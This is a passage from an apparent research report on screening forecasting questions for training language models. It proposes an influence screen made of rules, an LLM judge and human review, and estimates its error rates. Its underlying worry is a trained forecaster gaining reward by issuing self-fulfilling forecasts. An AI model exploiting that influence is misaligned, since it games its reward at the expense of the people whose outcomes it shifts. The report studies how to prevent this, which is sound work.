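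A commenter on the online collection says the forecasting site Metaculus has a category of self-resolving questions, whose answers depend at least partly on how users predict they will resolve. The commenter says users had manipulated at least one. Any screen that checks the resolution criteria should catch these questions, because the influence is built into the rules.

### One model's answer among many

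Most of this evidence is about prominent forecasts. French television broadcast the exit polls, and traders watch FiveThirtyEight on election night. In the experiments, researchers showed each participant the prediction. A language model's answer to one user usually gets much less attention, and readers can compare it with polls, betting odds and other models. An ordinary model's forecast is therefore likely to have a smaller effect than these studies measured, perhaps much smaller.

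If a million depositors privately ask the same chatbot whether their bank is safe, they will get similar answers, which could affect the bank as much as a newspaper headline. None of these experiments tests the effect of giving many people the same forecast in private, and none studies depositors, although a bank run is the case where, in theory, a forecaster has the most to gain.

Influence may also grow as models get better. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025) models people who face a shared risk and decide whether to trust forecasts of the group's behavior based on past accuracy. If people behave this way, forecasters with better records have more influence, and an estimate of *b* from today's models would be too low for later ones. In the paper's setting, searching for stable, accurate forecasts could also, with high probability, produce the worst result for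 the group. Real people may not follow track records so closely. In the five-round game, participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed near 58% even though its accuracy improved.

The evidence differs greatly from one type of question to another:

| Question type | How a forecast could change the outcome | Best evidence | How sure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-resolving question | Users' forecasts help to settle the answer | The question's own rules | Certain |
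| A named person's choice | The person learns of the forecast and follows or defies it | Experiments by Naito and Shirado | Good that believing in a predictor changes choices; weak that the content of the forecast does |
| Election turnout | People stay home when the result looks settled | French reform studied by Morton and colleagues | Fairly strong for near-certain results, mixed for ordinary forecasts |
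| Election winner | Turnout falls unevenly, or voters join the expected winner | Voting game by Westwood and colleagues, plus the French reform | Weak; even the direction is uncertain |
| Size of an epidemic | Governments and the public respond to a warning | The 2014 Ebola projection | Plausible, but a single case with no comparison |
| Market price within hours | Traders act on the forecast | The 2018 FiveThirtyEight error | Moderate for brief moves, weak for lasting ones |
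| A patient's outcome | Doctors treat, or stop treating | How doctors use risk scores | Clear mechanism; size depends on the treatment |
| Bank run | Depositors withdraw their money | Theoretical models | Clear mechanism, unknown size |
| Arrival of AGI | Investors, companies and regulators plan around a date | Comparison with Moore's Law by Sarma and colleagues | Weak; direction uncertain |
| Rain tomorrow | None | Basic physics | Practically certain that there is no effect |

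## Building an influence screen, and how accurate such filters have proved

Evidence on how people respond to forecasts is fairly good for a few kinds of question but thin for most, so a screen has to estimate how strongly a published forecast could change each question's outcome. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a screen, or even a complete design. Developers already use most of the parts for other purposes, including prompts that sort questions by topic, language models that judge question quality, and human reviewers. The three-stage design described here is assembled from those parts, and its accuracy has to be guessed from filters that do related jobs.

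### Category rules, a judge and human review

The screen starts with simple rules that sort questions by type. They pass questions whose outcomes no reader can affect, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and flag questions that forecasts influence by design, such as the self-resolving questions on Metaculus. The rest go to a language model.

*ForecastCompass* (2026), which describes a system for guiding forecasting agents, includes a prompt that could do the sorting. It has a language model match each new question to a category and subcategory, or propose new ones if nothing fits. Another prompt is for deciding whether to add the proposals to the list. To turn this into the first stage of an influence screen, a developer would attach a default verdict to each subcategory.

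The screen's verdict has to depend on the outcome being forecast, not just the topic. For example, readers of a hurricane forecast can affect how many people the storm kills but not whether it reaches Florida.

Another simple rule would flag questions that people ask about their own lives. Play-money sites such as Manifold have many of these, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends removing them from forecasting benchmarks because they are irrelevant. It mentions two existing methods, a single cleaning prompt and a multi-step check. An influence screen would instead remove them because the person who asked usually reads the forecasts and controls the outcome.

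A language model, the *judge*, then answers the same five questions about everything the rules didn't settle:

1. Who will see the forecast before the question resolves?
2. Could any of them change the outcome, alone or together?
3. What is the chance of the event if the published forecast is 10%, and what is it if the published forecast is 90%?
4. How soon would they have to act?
5. Who controls the resolution source?

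The developer has to supply most of the information about the audience. Asking whether people could change the outcome "together" extends the CFTC staff's warning beyond one person or a small group to cases like a bank run.

The two probabilities give an estimate of *b*, the strength of influence. If the judge's probabilities are 20% and 36%, then *b* is about 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2. But a language model's answers can vary between runs. If each probability typically varies by five points, the estimate of *b* varies by about 0.09, nearly as large as the values the screen has to tell apart. Averaging ten runs reduces that variation to about 0.03, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

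The developer can then set thresholds. For example, the screen could pass a question if *b* is below 0.1, flag it if *b* is above 0.3, and send anything in between to human reviewers. In the straight-line model, the best-scoring forecast is at most five points from the truth when *b* is below 0.1. The screen can also pass moderately negative values, because a forecaster gains little from a self-defeating forecast. Conditional questions also need a check on whether the forecast could affect which condition occurs.

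In doubtful cases, two reviewers separately answer the same questions as the judge, without seeing its answers, and the forecasting question stays flagged if they disagree. They should also check a random sample of the questions the judge passed, because its misses would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Six questions through the screen

Suppose a service with several million readers publishes each forecast as soon as its model makes it. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the screen would sort the questions.

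| Question | Chance if 10% is published | Chance if 90% is published | Estimated *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the hurricane make landfall in Florida by Friday? | Not needed | Not needed | 0 | Rule passes it |
| Will I go to the gym three times this week? | Not needed | Not needed | Unknown | Rule flags it |
| Will the Federal Reserve cut interest rates at its next meeting? | 38% | 44% | 0.075 | Human review, because the runs range from 0 to 0.2 |
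| Will this company announce at least 1,000 layoffs this quarter? | 20% | 36% | 0.2 | Human review |
| Will Bitcoin be above a stated price at noon tomorrow? | 49% | 51% | 0.025 | Pass, with a warning about the source |
| Will the US report at least 2,000 measles cases this year? | 52% | 44% | −0.1 | Pass |

The interest-rate question is hard for the judge because the influence is indirect. The forecast would have to change what traders expect, and the committee would have to want to avoid surprising them. A human reviewer can find out how closely traders follow the service. Traders already have a forecast backed by money in futures prices, so one more model's number probably adds little, and the reviewer would approve the question. If large funds began to trade on the service's forecasts, the reviewer should flag the same question.

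Layoffs are even harder to judge, because a forecast could make them more or less likely. A high forecast might push down the share price and strengthen the case for cutting costs. It might also make executives postpone the announcement, or make worried employees leave, so that the company has fewer people to dismiss. The judge has to combine these effects into two numbers. Large American employers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so a forecast made after the notice is too late to affect the decision. The company also has some control over the resolution source, since it chooses what to announce and could cut 990 jobs instead of 1,000. Without a public notice, a careful reviewer would probably keep the flag.

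For Bitcoin, the resolution source is the bigger problem. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models traders who manipulate the spot price (the price for immediate purchase) because their bets settle on it. They profit at other bettors' expense and make the spot price less informative. The screen should record this weakness separately from the forecast's influence on the outcome.

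The measles question is adapted from a set generated with language models in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). A high forecast might lead parents to vaccinate their children, which would make the forecast less accurate. A model rewarded by the Brier score has almost no reason to exploit this influence, so the question can stay even though readers could affect the outcome.

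### How well FutureSearch's verifiers worked

Bosse and his co-authors work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI systems for research and forecasting. Their pipeline is the closest existing model for the judge. They started with 2,500 *seeds*, texts such as news articles and company forecasts, and had language-model agents with web access turn them into 14,073 questions. Other agents then checked each question:

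- **Quality.** Would more research and better judgment lead to a better forecast?
- **Ambiguity.** Would everyone agree on the answer once the source is available?
- **Resolvability.** Could an AI agent find the answer by itself?
- **Triviality.** Does a simple forecast come out below 2% or above 98%?

Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that got the top rating on the quality, ambiguity and resolvability checks. They dropped the triviality check because it would have removed so few questions. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, about 11% of the total.

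In one of several tests of the result, outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions. They fully rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and rejected another 25 (16.8%) as trivial or uninteresting. The paper says they accepted 122, but the counts would then add up to 159. The 122 is almost certainly a misprint for 112, which matches the printed 75.2% and brings the total to 149.

An expert forecaster also resolved 100 random questions by hand and decided that three should be *annulled*, meaning they had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). The estimate is above 3% because they start by treating every rate as equally likely, which in effect adds one valid and one annulled question to the sample. The automated resolver, a group of agents that looked up the answers, made four mistakes on the same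 100 questions, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%).

FutureSearch's own summary, *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, compares the annulment rate of the generated questions with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write and edit the questions. The interval for the generated questions just reaches 8%, so they are probably no worse than Metaculus's, and perhaps better. The summary omits the outside forecasters' ratings, which are less favorable. Both results can hold because an unclear question can still resolve without trouble if the unclear case never comes up.

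This is somewhat encouraging for an influence judge. None of the verifiers checks whether a forecast could change the outcome, but the prompt for the simple forecast has the model consider the incentives and power of influential people, with Putin's personal control over Russia's military responses as an example. A model with web access can plausibly work out who controls an outcome, which is about half of what the judge must determine.

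However, all of these figures describe the questions that the pipeline kept. Nobody rated the 12,574 it discarded, so the number of good questions among them is unknown. FutureSearch didn't need to know, because it needed only enough questions for a benchmark and could always generate more. For a developer who worries about losing the training questions that users care about, the number of good questions discarded is the most important figure.

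### A date filter that failed

Developers often rely on a search engine's date filter to keep later information out of a backtest. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched Google for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limited the results to pages from before the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. A language model then scored each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). They repeated the test on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions.

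| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page of strong leakage | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The 71% is a harsh measure because a question counts against the filter if even one page in a hundred leaks. The rate per page is a fairer comparison with an influence screen, which evaluates questions one at a time. But a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff, a poor result for a filter with only one thing to check.

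The leaks also improved the model's scores. On 93 yes-or-no questions, a model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With strongly leaking pages, it scored 0.108.

The filter failed because it relied on page dates, which don't reliably show when a page's contents were written. Websites update old pages. In one case the filter returned a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a December 2023 missile launch, which gave away the answer. Some pages report the wrong date. A timeline that runs up to 2025 without mentioning a war also reveals that there was no war.

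Category rules carry a similar risk because they use a question's topic as a proxy for whether people can affect the outcome. A rule that passes everything labeled "natural events" would let through questions about wildfires, and nobody would notice the mistake from the label alone. El Lahib and colleagues found the problem by reading the pages the filter had let through, and a developer would likewise have to read the questions that passed.

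### Do people agree on who controls an outcome?

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) contains the closest thing to a test of an influence screen, although the study had a different purpose. It compared 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures with markets about outside events. A text rule identified the personal markets by openings such as "Will I" or "Can I". Two research assistants then labeled samples of the questions without seeing the rule's decisions or the outcomes.

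The assistants confirmed the rule's classification for 98.5% to 99.5% of 200 randomly chosen personal markets and 98% to 99% of 100 randomly chosen outside ones. So a simple rule can identify one kind of question whose outcome a reader controls, provided that the wording makes that control clear.

Another rule was meant to flag personal questions in which "Yes" would be bad news for the asker, such as a relapse or a missed deadline. Between 86% and 90% of its flags were correct, but it caught only an estimated 47% of the questions it should have (95% interval 35% to 66%). Chen and colleagues had refined the rule by reading every question it flagged, along with keyword listings of the questions it didn't. Reading the flags exposes false alarms, but misses are scattered among thousands of other questions, and these showed up because the assistants had also labeled a random sample.

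The assistants had trouble with a judgment that an influence screen requires. They agreed on how much an outcome depends on the asker for only 65% of questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed almost perfectly on whether a question was about the asker at all, with a kappa of 0.98.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the question's title, which gives too little information. Reviewers who also had the resolution criteria and facts about the audience might do better. But they would also have to judge how people respond to a forecast, which seems harder than judging control.

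The judge's accuracy is hard to measure if people disagree this much, because there is no reliable answer to compare it with. In the date-filter study, the language model matched the human labels exactly on 76.1% of 134 pages, after El Lahib and colleagues combined the two lowest scores. The two annotators labeled separate pages and then settled their differences by discussion, so the study doesn't show how often two people working alone would have agreed. The researchers also used those labels to check the prompt while they were developing it, which may have inflated the match rate. The size of a forecast's influence is also partly a guess, unlike whether a page contains later information, which is a question of fact.

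### A judge with the forecaster's blind spots

The easiest model to use as the judge is the one the developer is already training. But it may pass a question about a company because it fails to detect that the company's managers read the forecasts. Training on that question can still reward forecasts that bring about their own outcomes, even though a model that is unaware of its influence can't use it on purpose.

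Asking several copies of the same model doesn't help much. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that 1,000 agents built on one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the standard formula for correlated opinions, that implies a correlation of about 0.7, so three copies would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study used only yes-or-no factual questions, some about common misconceptions, so it may exaggerate how often the copies make the same mistake.

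FutureSearch's resolver shows the same problem in practice. Three agents, all built on Gemini 3 Pro, looked up each answer. The two with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on about 100. None of the three would have annulled any questions. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, a model from another developer, which the pipeline consulted only when the Gemini agents disagreed. Opus still missed cases, but its different bias made it more useful than a fourth copy of Gemini would have been.

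El Lahib and colleagues used the same model as judge and forecaster, and they recommend that future audits use different ones. A developer can apply this from the start. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to write forecasting questions from the plans of economics experiments and GPT-6 Astra to review them for consistency, duplicates, units and clarity. Using different models is sensible but not a complete solution, since models from different developers learn from much of the same text. Neither model would detect that an obscure forecasting page has devoted readers at one company. The developer's records of who visits the page would be more useful there than another model.

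### What the errors add up to

Suppose a developer screens 52,183 questions, the size of Chandak and colleagues' OpenForesight set, which is a backtest but realistic in size. Suppose 10% of the questions are influenceable, and the screen catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Influenceable | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 5,218 | 46,965 | 52,183 |
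| Flagged | 4,174 | 9,393 | 13,567 |
| Kept | 1,044 | 37,572 | 38,616 |

The screen cuts the influenceable share of questions from 10% to 2.7%, but it also removes 9,393 harmless ones. Although it classifies both kinds of question correctly 80% of the time, more than two-thirds of the questions it flags are harmless, because harmless questions outnumber influenceable ones nine to one.

Nobody knows the true share of influenceable questions, and it makes a large difference:

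| Influenceable share | Caught | Harmless questions flagged | Influenceable questions left | Their share of what is kept | Harmless questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 20% | 209 | 0.5% | 10,228 |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 1,044 | 2.7% | 9,393 |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 3,131 | 9.7% | 7,306 |
| 10% | 47% | 1% | 2,766 | 5.6% | 470 |

The screen in the last row is roughly modeled on the keyword rule that found 47% of its targets and seldom flagged anything else. It leaves more than twice as many influenceable questions in the set as the screen that catches 80% of them, but discards only a twentieth as many harmless ones. If only 2% of questions are influenceable, the 80% screen discards about 12 harmless questions for each influenceable one it catches, so a developer might reasonably decide not to use that screen.

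Human review can recover some of the losses. Suppose reviewers look at all 13,567 flagged questions, restore three-quarters of the harmless ones, and mistakenly restore a tenth of the influenceable ones. The harmless questions lost fall to 2,348, and the influenceable share of the training set rises slightly, to 3.2%. Bosse and colleagues found that a person took an average of 13 minutes to settle one question, even with AI help. If judging influence takes as long, reviewing every flagged question once would take about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, and a second reviewer would double that. The design therefore sends only doubtful cases to people.

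The number of misses also doesn't show how much each one matters. In the earlier examples, a forecaster gained about 0.001 per question from weak influence and 0.05 from strong influence. At those rates, 1,000 missed questions with weak influence would offer a total gain of about 1, while 50 with strong influence would offer 2.5. A screen that misses 20% of influenceable questions could therefore be excellent or nearly useless, depending on which ones it misses. Developers should test it mainly on questions where strong influence seems possible, even if these are rare.

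### Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise

The results of these other filters can be checked against evidence. An ambiguous question leads readers to disagree or causes a dispute when it is resolved. A reviewer can find a leaked answer by reading the page. But if a company cuts jobs after a published forecast gave that a 70% chance, neither the question nor the outcome shows whether the company would have cut them anyway.

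Collecting more outcomes doesn't show whether the forecasts influenced them. Chen and colleagues found that 45.0% of the personal markets on Manifold resolved to Yes, although their final prices implied 49.4%. The people these markets were about could see the prices and control the outcomes. Perhaps optimistic prices encouraged some of them to go to the gym, and only 40% of the markets would have resolved to Yes otherwise. Perhaps public attention gave others an early feeling of success and made them less likely to go. The gap between 45.0% and 49.4% is consistent with either effect.

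The same difficulty affects studies of real prediction markets. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a published price can become a public signal that people act on, and gives the market on Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race as the clearest recent case. But it says that nobody can yet separate the effect of the price from that of the rest of the news, and that the size of the effect is an open question. Separating them would take natural experiments, in which something moves the price without changing anything else about the event.

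### Publishing forecasts for a random half of the questions

A developer could instead run an experiment in which the model forecasts every question and the developer publishes a random half of the forecasts, withholding the rest. Because the choice is random, the two groups should differ only in whether anyone could read the forecast, so any systematic difference in outcomes is the effect of publication.

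The experiment needs many questions because each one supplies a single Yes or No, which reveals little about the event's true chance of happening, or what Lee and colleagues call its "hidden probability". Suppose half of the events happen when the forecasts stay in storage and 55% happen when the developer publishes them. An 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 1,600 questions in each group. FutureWorld yields about 320 usable questions a day, so it could collect the 3,200 needed in ten days. However, a one-day deadline gives readers little time to react, and questions with longer deadlines would take longer to collect.

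The developer can manage with fewer questions in two ways. One is to subtract each forecast from its outcome before comparing the groups, which removes the variation that the forecaster already predicted. With forecasts as accurate as the best in FutureSearch's test, which had a Brier score of 0.134, about 840 questions per group would be enough. The other is to compare later market prices instead of outcomes, since prices vary much less. But traders may move a price simply because they read the forecast, even if the event itself is no more likely, and the developer could mistake that for influence over the event. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, mostly in markets with few traders.

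If high forecasts make events more likely and low forecasts make them less likely, the two effects can cancel, and the groups will look the same overall. The researchers should therefore compare high forecasts with high forecasts and low with low. Even then, they would learn the effect of publishing a forecast at all, not *b*, the effect of publishing a higher number instead of a lower one. To estimate *b*, they could have two good models forecast each question and publish one of the two forecasts at random. If the forecasts are 40% and 60% and *b* is 0.2, the share of events that happen should differ by four percentage points between the groups, which takes about 2,450 questions per group to detect.

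This experiment can't label individual questions, since each question's forecast is either published or not, but it can show whether the judge's categories mean anything. Suppose publication shifts the chance of an influenceable event by 20 points, and the screen is the earlier one that catches 80% of influenceable questions and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. About 31% of the flagged questions are truly influenceable, so their average shift is about six points, which could be detected with roughly 1,000 questions per group. Only 2.7% of the questions that pass are influenceable, so their average shift is about half a point. Detecting that would take about 134,000 questions per group, far more than the screen kept. An experiment of realistic size could therefore detect influence among the flagged questions, but it could hardly prove that the questions that pass are safe.

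The result would also apply only to one service at one time, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment when the audience grows. A published forecast can also affect outcomes in the unpublished group, as when a warning about one bank alarms the customers of another whose forecast was not published. This spillover makes the two groups look more alike than they should, and the developer could reduce it by assigning each industry or region entirely to one group.

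Some questions are too dangerous to include in the experiment. A responsible developer would not publish an alarming forecast about a bank at random to see whether depositors panic, or withhold a useful warning about an epidemic. For these questions, the developer would have to rely on natural experiments, such as the FiveThirtyEight error in 2018, or assume that the influence is strong and flag the question. The experiment would work best on questions where people can easily change the outcome with little harm, such as which words an executive will say on an earnings call.

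## What filtering does to the mix of training questions

Even a screen that made no mistakes would change what a model trains on, because influenceable questions are more common in some topics than in others. The natural objection to screening is that it would leave mostly questions about unimportant events, slow processes and the weather, while the people who use forecasts want to know about wars, elections, laws and jobs. (Training only on backtests needs no screen and avoids the problem.)

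### Useful forecasts and influential ones

A forecast is useful to a reader if it could change what that reader does, which is also how a forecast influences events. Useful questions therefore overlap with the ones that should be flagged, and a screen that removed every question whose readers can act would remove most of the useful ones.

But people can act on a forecast without affecting the event. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two policy makers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which makes sense only if dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, which requires only a prediction of rain. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems are like the umbrella decision.

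Suppose a wedding planner can hire a tent for $2,000, and rain without a tent would cost $10,000. Hiring the tent pays off if the chance of rain is above 20%. A planner who would have guessed 10% but reads an accurate forecast of 40% hires the tent and saves $2,000 on average, even though the forecast has no effect on the rain.

Financial hedging often works the same way. An importer who must pay a supplier in euros in three months can fix the exchange rate today, and that trade is too small to move the euro. But thousands of importers acting on the same forecast might move it.

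So it helps to ask separately which readers can only adapt to an outcome and which could change it:

| Question | Readers who adapt | People who could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the hurricane reach Florida by Friday? | Families who leave the coast | Nobody |
| Will the US drug regulator approve this eye drug by 31 December? | Rival companies, investors, patients | The regulator's staff |
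| Will the US report at least 2,000 measles cases this year? | Hospitals ordering supplies | Parents, health officials |
| Will depositors start a run on this bank? | Depositors | Depositors |

The eye drug question is valuable mostly to people who have no say in the decision. The regulator's staff have the trial data and a legal standard to apply, so a published forecast gives them little reason to decide differently. Many questions about official decisions are probably like this, so a screen that flagged them all because people decide the outcome would discard good questions.

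The bank run is different because withdrawing money protects a reader but also causes the run. The forecast's value to readers is hardest to separate from its influence on the outcome in this case, so the screen should be strictest here.

Screening can also remove low-stakes questions. Whether a stranger will go to the gym this week matters little to nearly everyone, and the stranger can easily change the outcome. Removing such questions raises the average stakes of the training set, but it also excludes questions that the people involved may care about more than any hurricane.

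### An estimate from 1,499 questions

Bosse and colleagues grouped their finished questions by content into 12 topics and had GPT-5.2 name the topics. They built the set to test forecasters, not train them, but they aimed for consequential questions, so it is a reasonable stand-in for what users might ask.

Two crude rules show how much filtering could distort the mix of training questions. A strict rule drops every topic in which people decide the outcomes. A looser rule also keeps topics where a forecast seems unlikely to have much effect because the result depends on many people, on experts or on engineering problems.

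| Topic | Questions | Share | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory and policy actions | 337 | 22.5% | Drop | Drop |
| US government and public policy | 189 | 12.6% | Drop | Drop |
| Macroeconomics and markets | 176 | 11.7% | Drop | Keep |
| International security and diplomacy | 168 | 11.2% | Drop | Drop |
| Court cases and investigations | 150 | 10.0% | Drop | Keep |
| Gaza war diplomacy | 121 | 8.1% | Drop | Drop |
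| Sports and politics forecasts | 97 | 6.5% | Drop | Keep |
| Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather | 84 | 5.6% | Keep | Keep |
| Iran nuclear program oversight | 61 | 4.1% | Drop | Drop |
| Commercial space launches and regulation | 58 | 3.9% | Drop | Keep |
| COP30 climate negotiations | 29 | 1.9% | Drop | Drop |
| Elections and vote outcomes | 29 | 1.9% | Drop | Drop |
| **Questions left** | | | **84 (5.6%)** | **565 (37.7%)** |

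The objection is almost completely right about the strict rule, which leaves only questions about the weather. The looser rule keeps more than a third of the questions but still removes all those about diplomacy, elections and lawmaking.

Both results are only illustrations, because the topics don't match the distinction that a screen has to make. Bosse and colleagues print five examples from each topic, and several are in surprising places:

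- The hurricane topic includes a question about solar flares, which is harmless, and one about whether the US weather agency will explicitly call the season "above-normal", which depends on what officials write.
- The space topic includes a question about whether regulators will let Boeing build more 737 MAX aircraft.
- The sports topic includes a question about how many leaders will attend an economic summit in South Korea.
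- The measles question is in the government topic, though it depends mainly on an infection and on parents.
- The markets topic includes a question about whether a company will join a stock index, which a committee decides.

Including courts is the most debatable choice in the looser rule. A single judge can decide a case, and the CFTC's staff worried about outcomes that depend on "one person or a small group." But judges have strong professional reasons to ignore forecasts. Dropping courts would reduce the looser total from 565 to 415 (27.7%).

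A sensible developer would not screen by topic alone, and a screen that judges each question separately does much less damage. Suppose the rules pass all 84 weather questions, and that 10% of questions are influenceable in the four other topics that the looser rule keeps and 30% in the remaining seven. These shares are invented. As in the earlier example, suppose the screen catches 80% of influenceable questions and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

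| Screening method | Weather | Markets, courts, sport, space | Politics and diplomacy | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 (6%) | 481 (32%) | 934 (62%) | 1,499 |
| Each question judged separately | 84 (8%) | 356 (35%) | 579 (57%) | 1,019 |
| Same, but half of harmless political questions flagged | 84 (10%) | 356 (43%) | 383 (47%) | 823 |
| Looser topic rule | 84 (15%) | 481 (85%) | 0 | 565 |
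| Strict topic rule | 84 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 84 |

In the second row, politics and diplomacy fall only from 62% to 57% of the mix. The third row is probably more realistic, because a cautious judge will raise more false alarms about politics than about football. Even there, nearly half of the remaining questions are political. The objection is therefore strong against blanket topic rules but fairly weak against a screen that examines questions individually and keeps those the forecast could influence only weakly.

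### Physical-world questions have problems of their own

A strict rule would also leave a set of questions less informative than 84 unrelated questions would be. Bosse and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 15 pairs of questions from each topic on a scale from 1 (completely different) to 4 (duplicates). The hurricane pairs averaged 1.60, compared with 1.32 overall and 1.00 for court cases. Several of the printed weather questions are about the number of named storms, the number of major hurricanes or the total storm energy in the same Atlantic season, so a busy season would push all of them towards Yes. If outcomes within the topic had an average correlation of 0.1, which is a guess, the 84 questions would carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

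The filters that developers already use also tend to remove questions about the physical world. The prompts from Bosse and colleagues steer the question writer away from earthquakes, because a forecaster can't do much better than look up how often they happen. They also discourage questions about share prices, for which the options market already supplies a forecast. Few questions would pass both a strict quality filter, which discards questions that need little judgment, and a strict influence screen, which discards questions where human decisions matter.

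Models also seem to do badly on weather questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports average scores of 49.1 for culture, 49.8 for weather and 63.2 for health, on an index where higher is better. The weather questions may just be hard, for example because their thresholds are close to the expected temperature. If so, the rewards would be mostly noise and a model would learn slowly from them.

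### Long deadlines and slow processes

"Slow" can mean that a question resolves a long time from now, or that the process it asks about changes slowly. The two have opposite effects on a screen, as these examples show:

| | Resolves soon | Resolves in years |
|---|---|---|
| **Can change overnight** | Will depositors start a run on this bank this week? Flag. | Will this bank fail by 2031? Flag, but one forecast may be forgotten by then. |
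| **Changes slowly** | Will the EU publish its new rules on scrapped cars by 31 December? Probably pass. | Will Japan's population be below 120 million in 2030? Pass. |

A long deadline gives people more time to react to a forecast. If a forecast has a 1% chance each week of prompting a company to make the change it predicts, its influence is negligible over one week, but the chance that the company acts on it within a year is 41%. A screen based on how soon readers would have to act will therefore tend to favor questions with short deadlines.

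This assumes that the forecast is as persuasive in December as in January. If newer information halves its effect every week, the total is only about 2%, no matter how far away the deadline is. Forecasts that become targets, as Moore's Law did, can keep their influence for decades, but most forecasts don't become targets.

Questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months should pass the screen, because governments and bodies like the EU move slowly and a forecast can hardly hurry them. But Bosse and colleagues noticed that these questions almost always resolve No, so a model learns little from them. If 5% resolve Yes, a model that answers 5% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of the individual plans. A training set with too many of these questions would reward a habit of predicting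 No.

Developers already tend to choose questions that resolve quickly, because they want their rewards soon. All the questions from Bosse and colleagues resolved within about three months of being written, and Han and colleagues use questions that resolve the next day. Chandak and colleagues had to go back five years to collect 20,000 well-traded questions from Manifold, partly because many of its markets resolve slowly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* adds that sorting training questions by date, which keeps a model from learning about later events too early, also teaches it to forecast only a short way ahead, because by the time it reaches the questions for June, it has already learned what happened in May.

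Chandak and colleagues indirectly tested whether practice on near events helps with distant ones, using questions that resolve as late as 2028. The answers don't exist yet, so they checked whether a model's forecasts were consistent with each other. For example, the chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. After training, consistency errors fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, according to the detailed results in the appendix, although the main text gives 44% and 19%. The model got worse at the basic check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. This is weak evidence about long-range accuracy, because forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong.

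### The mix is skewed before any screening

An influence screen doesn't start from a balanced set. Forecasting platforms reflect the interests of their users, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows with figures from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions from platforms and public databases. These are the counts for the three largest platforms in it:

| Topic | Manifold | Metaculus | Polymarket |
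|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 65 | 18 | 468 |
| Politics and governance | 16 | 128 | 188 |
| Economics and business | 13 | 55 | 154 |
| Security and defense | 9 | 109 | 12 |
| Science and technology | 66 | 172 | 15 |
| Environment and energy | 2 | 37 | 7 |
| Health, arts and other | 201 | 203 | 70 |
| **Total** | **372** | **722** | **914** |

About half of Polymarket's questions are about sports, and much of the rest is about cryptocurrency prices. Platforms generally overrepresent questions about American politics, economics and sport.

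Screening would make some of these skews worse. Dropping politics and security from the Polymarket questions would raise the share of sports from 51% to 66%. A rule that kept only the environment and energy questions would leave 46 of the 2,008 in the table, or 2.3%. That is less than half the share that the strict rule left in the set from Bosse and colleagues. Some of those 46 are probably about energy policy, which people decide. On Manifold, by contrast, screening would improve the mix by removing the many questions about users' own lives.

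Questions from news articles are skewed in different ways from those on the platforms. Newspapers report what happened much more often than what failed to happen, and they write little about a company after it closes. In OpenForesight, about 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are places. Questions that ask for a name are often about who will be appointed, elected or chosen, all of which people decide. Chandak and colleagues also removed questions with numeric answers, which would have included temperatures, prices and case counts. Their set may therefore contain an unusually high share of questions whose outcomes a forecast could influence, and a screen would remove more of them if a developer used the same method for live training.

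### Whether skill carries over to missing topics

A narrow mix of questions does little harm if what a model learns about hurricanes and football also makes it better at forecasting elections. Some evidence suggests that skill carries over, but no experiment described here has trained a model without questions about politics or economics and then tested it on them.

Chandak and colleagues trained their model, OpenForecaster8B, on forecasting questions, and it became better calibrated on three tests that don't involve the future: SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning in science and other academic subjects. A better calibrated model could, for example, admit that it doesn't know an answer instead of guessing.

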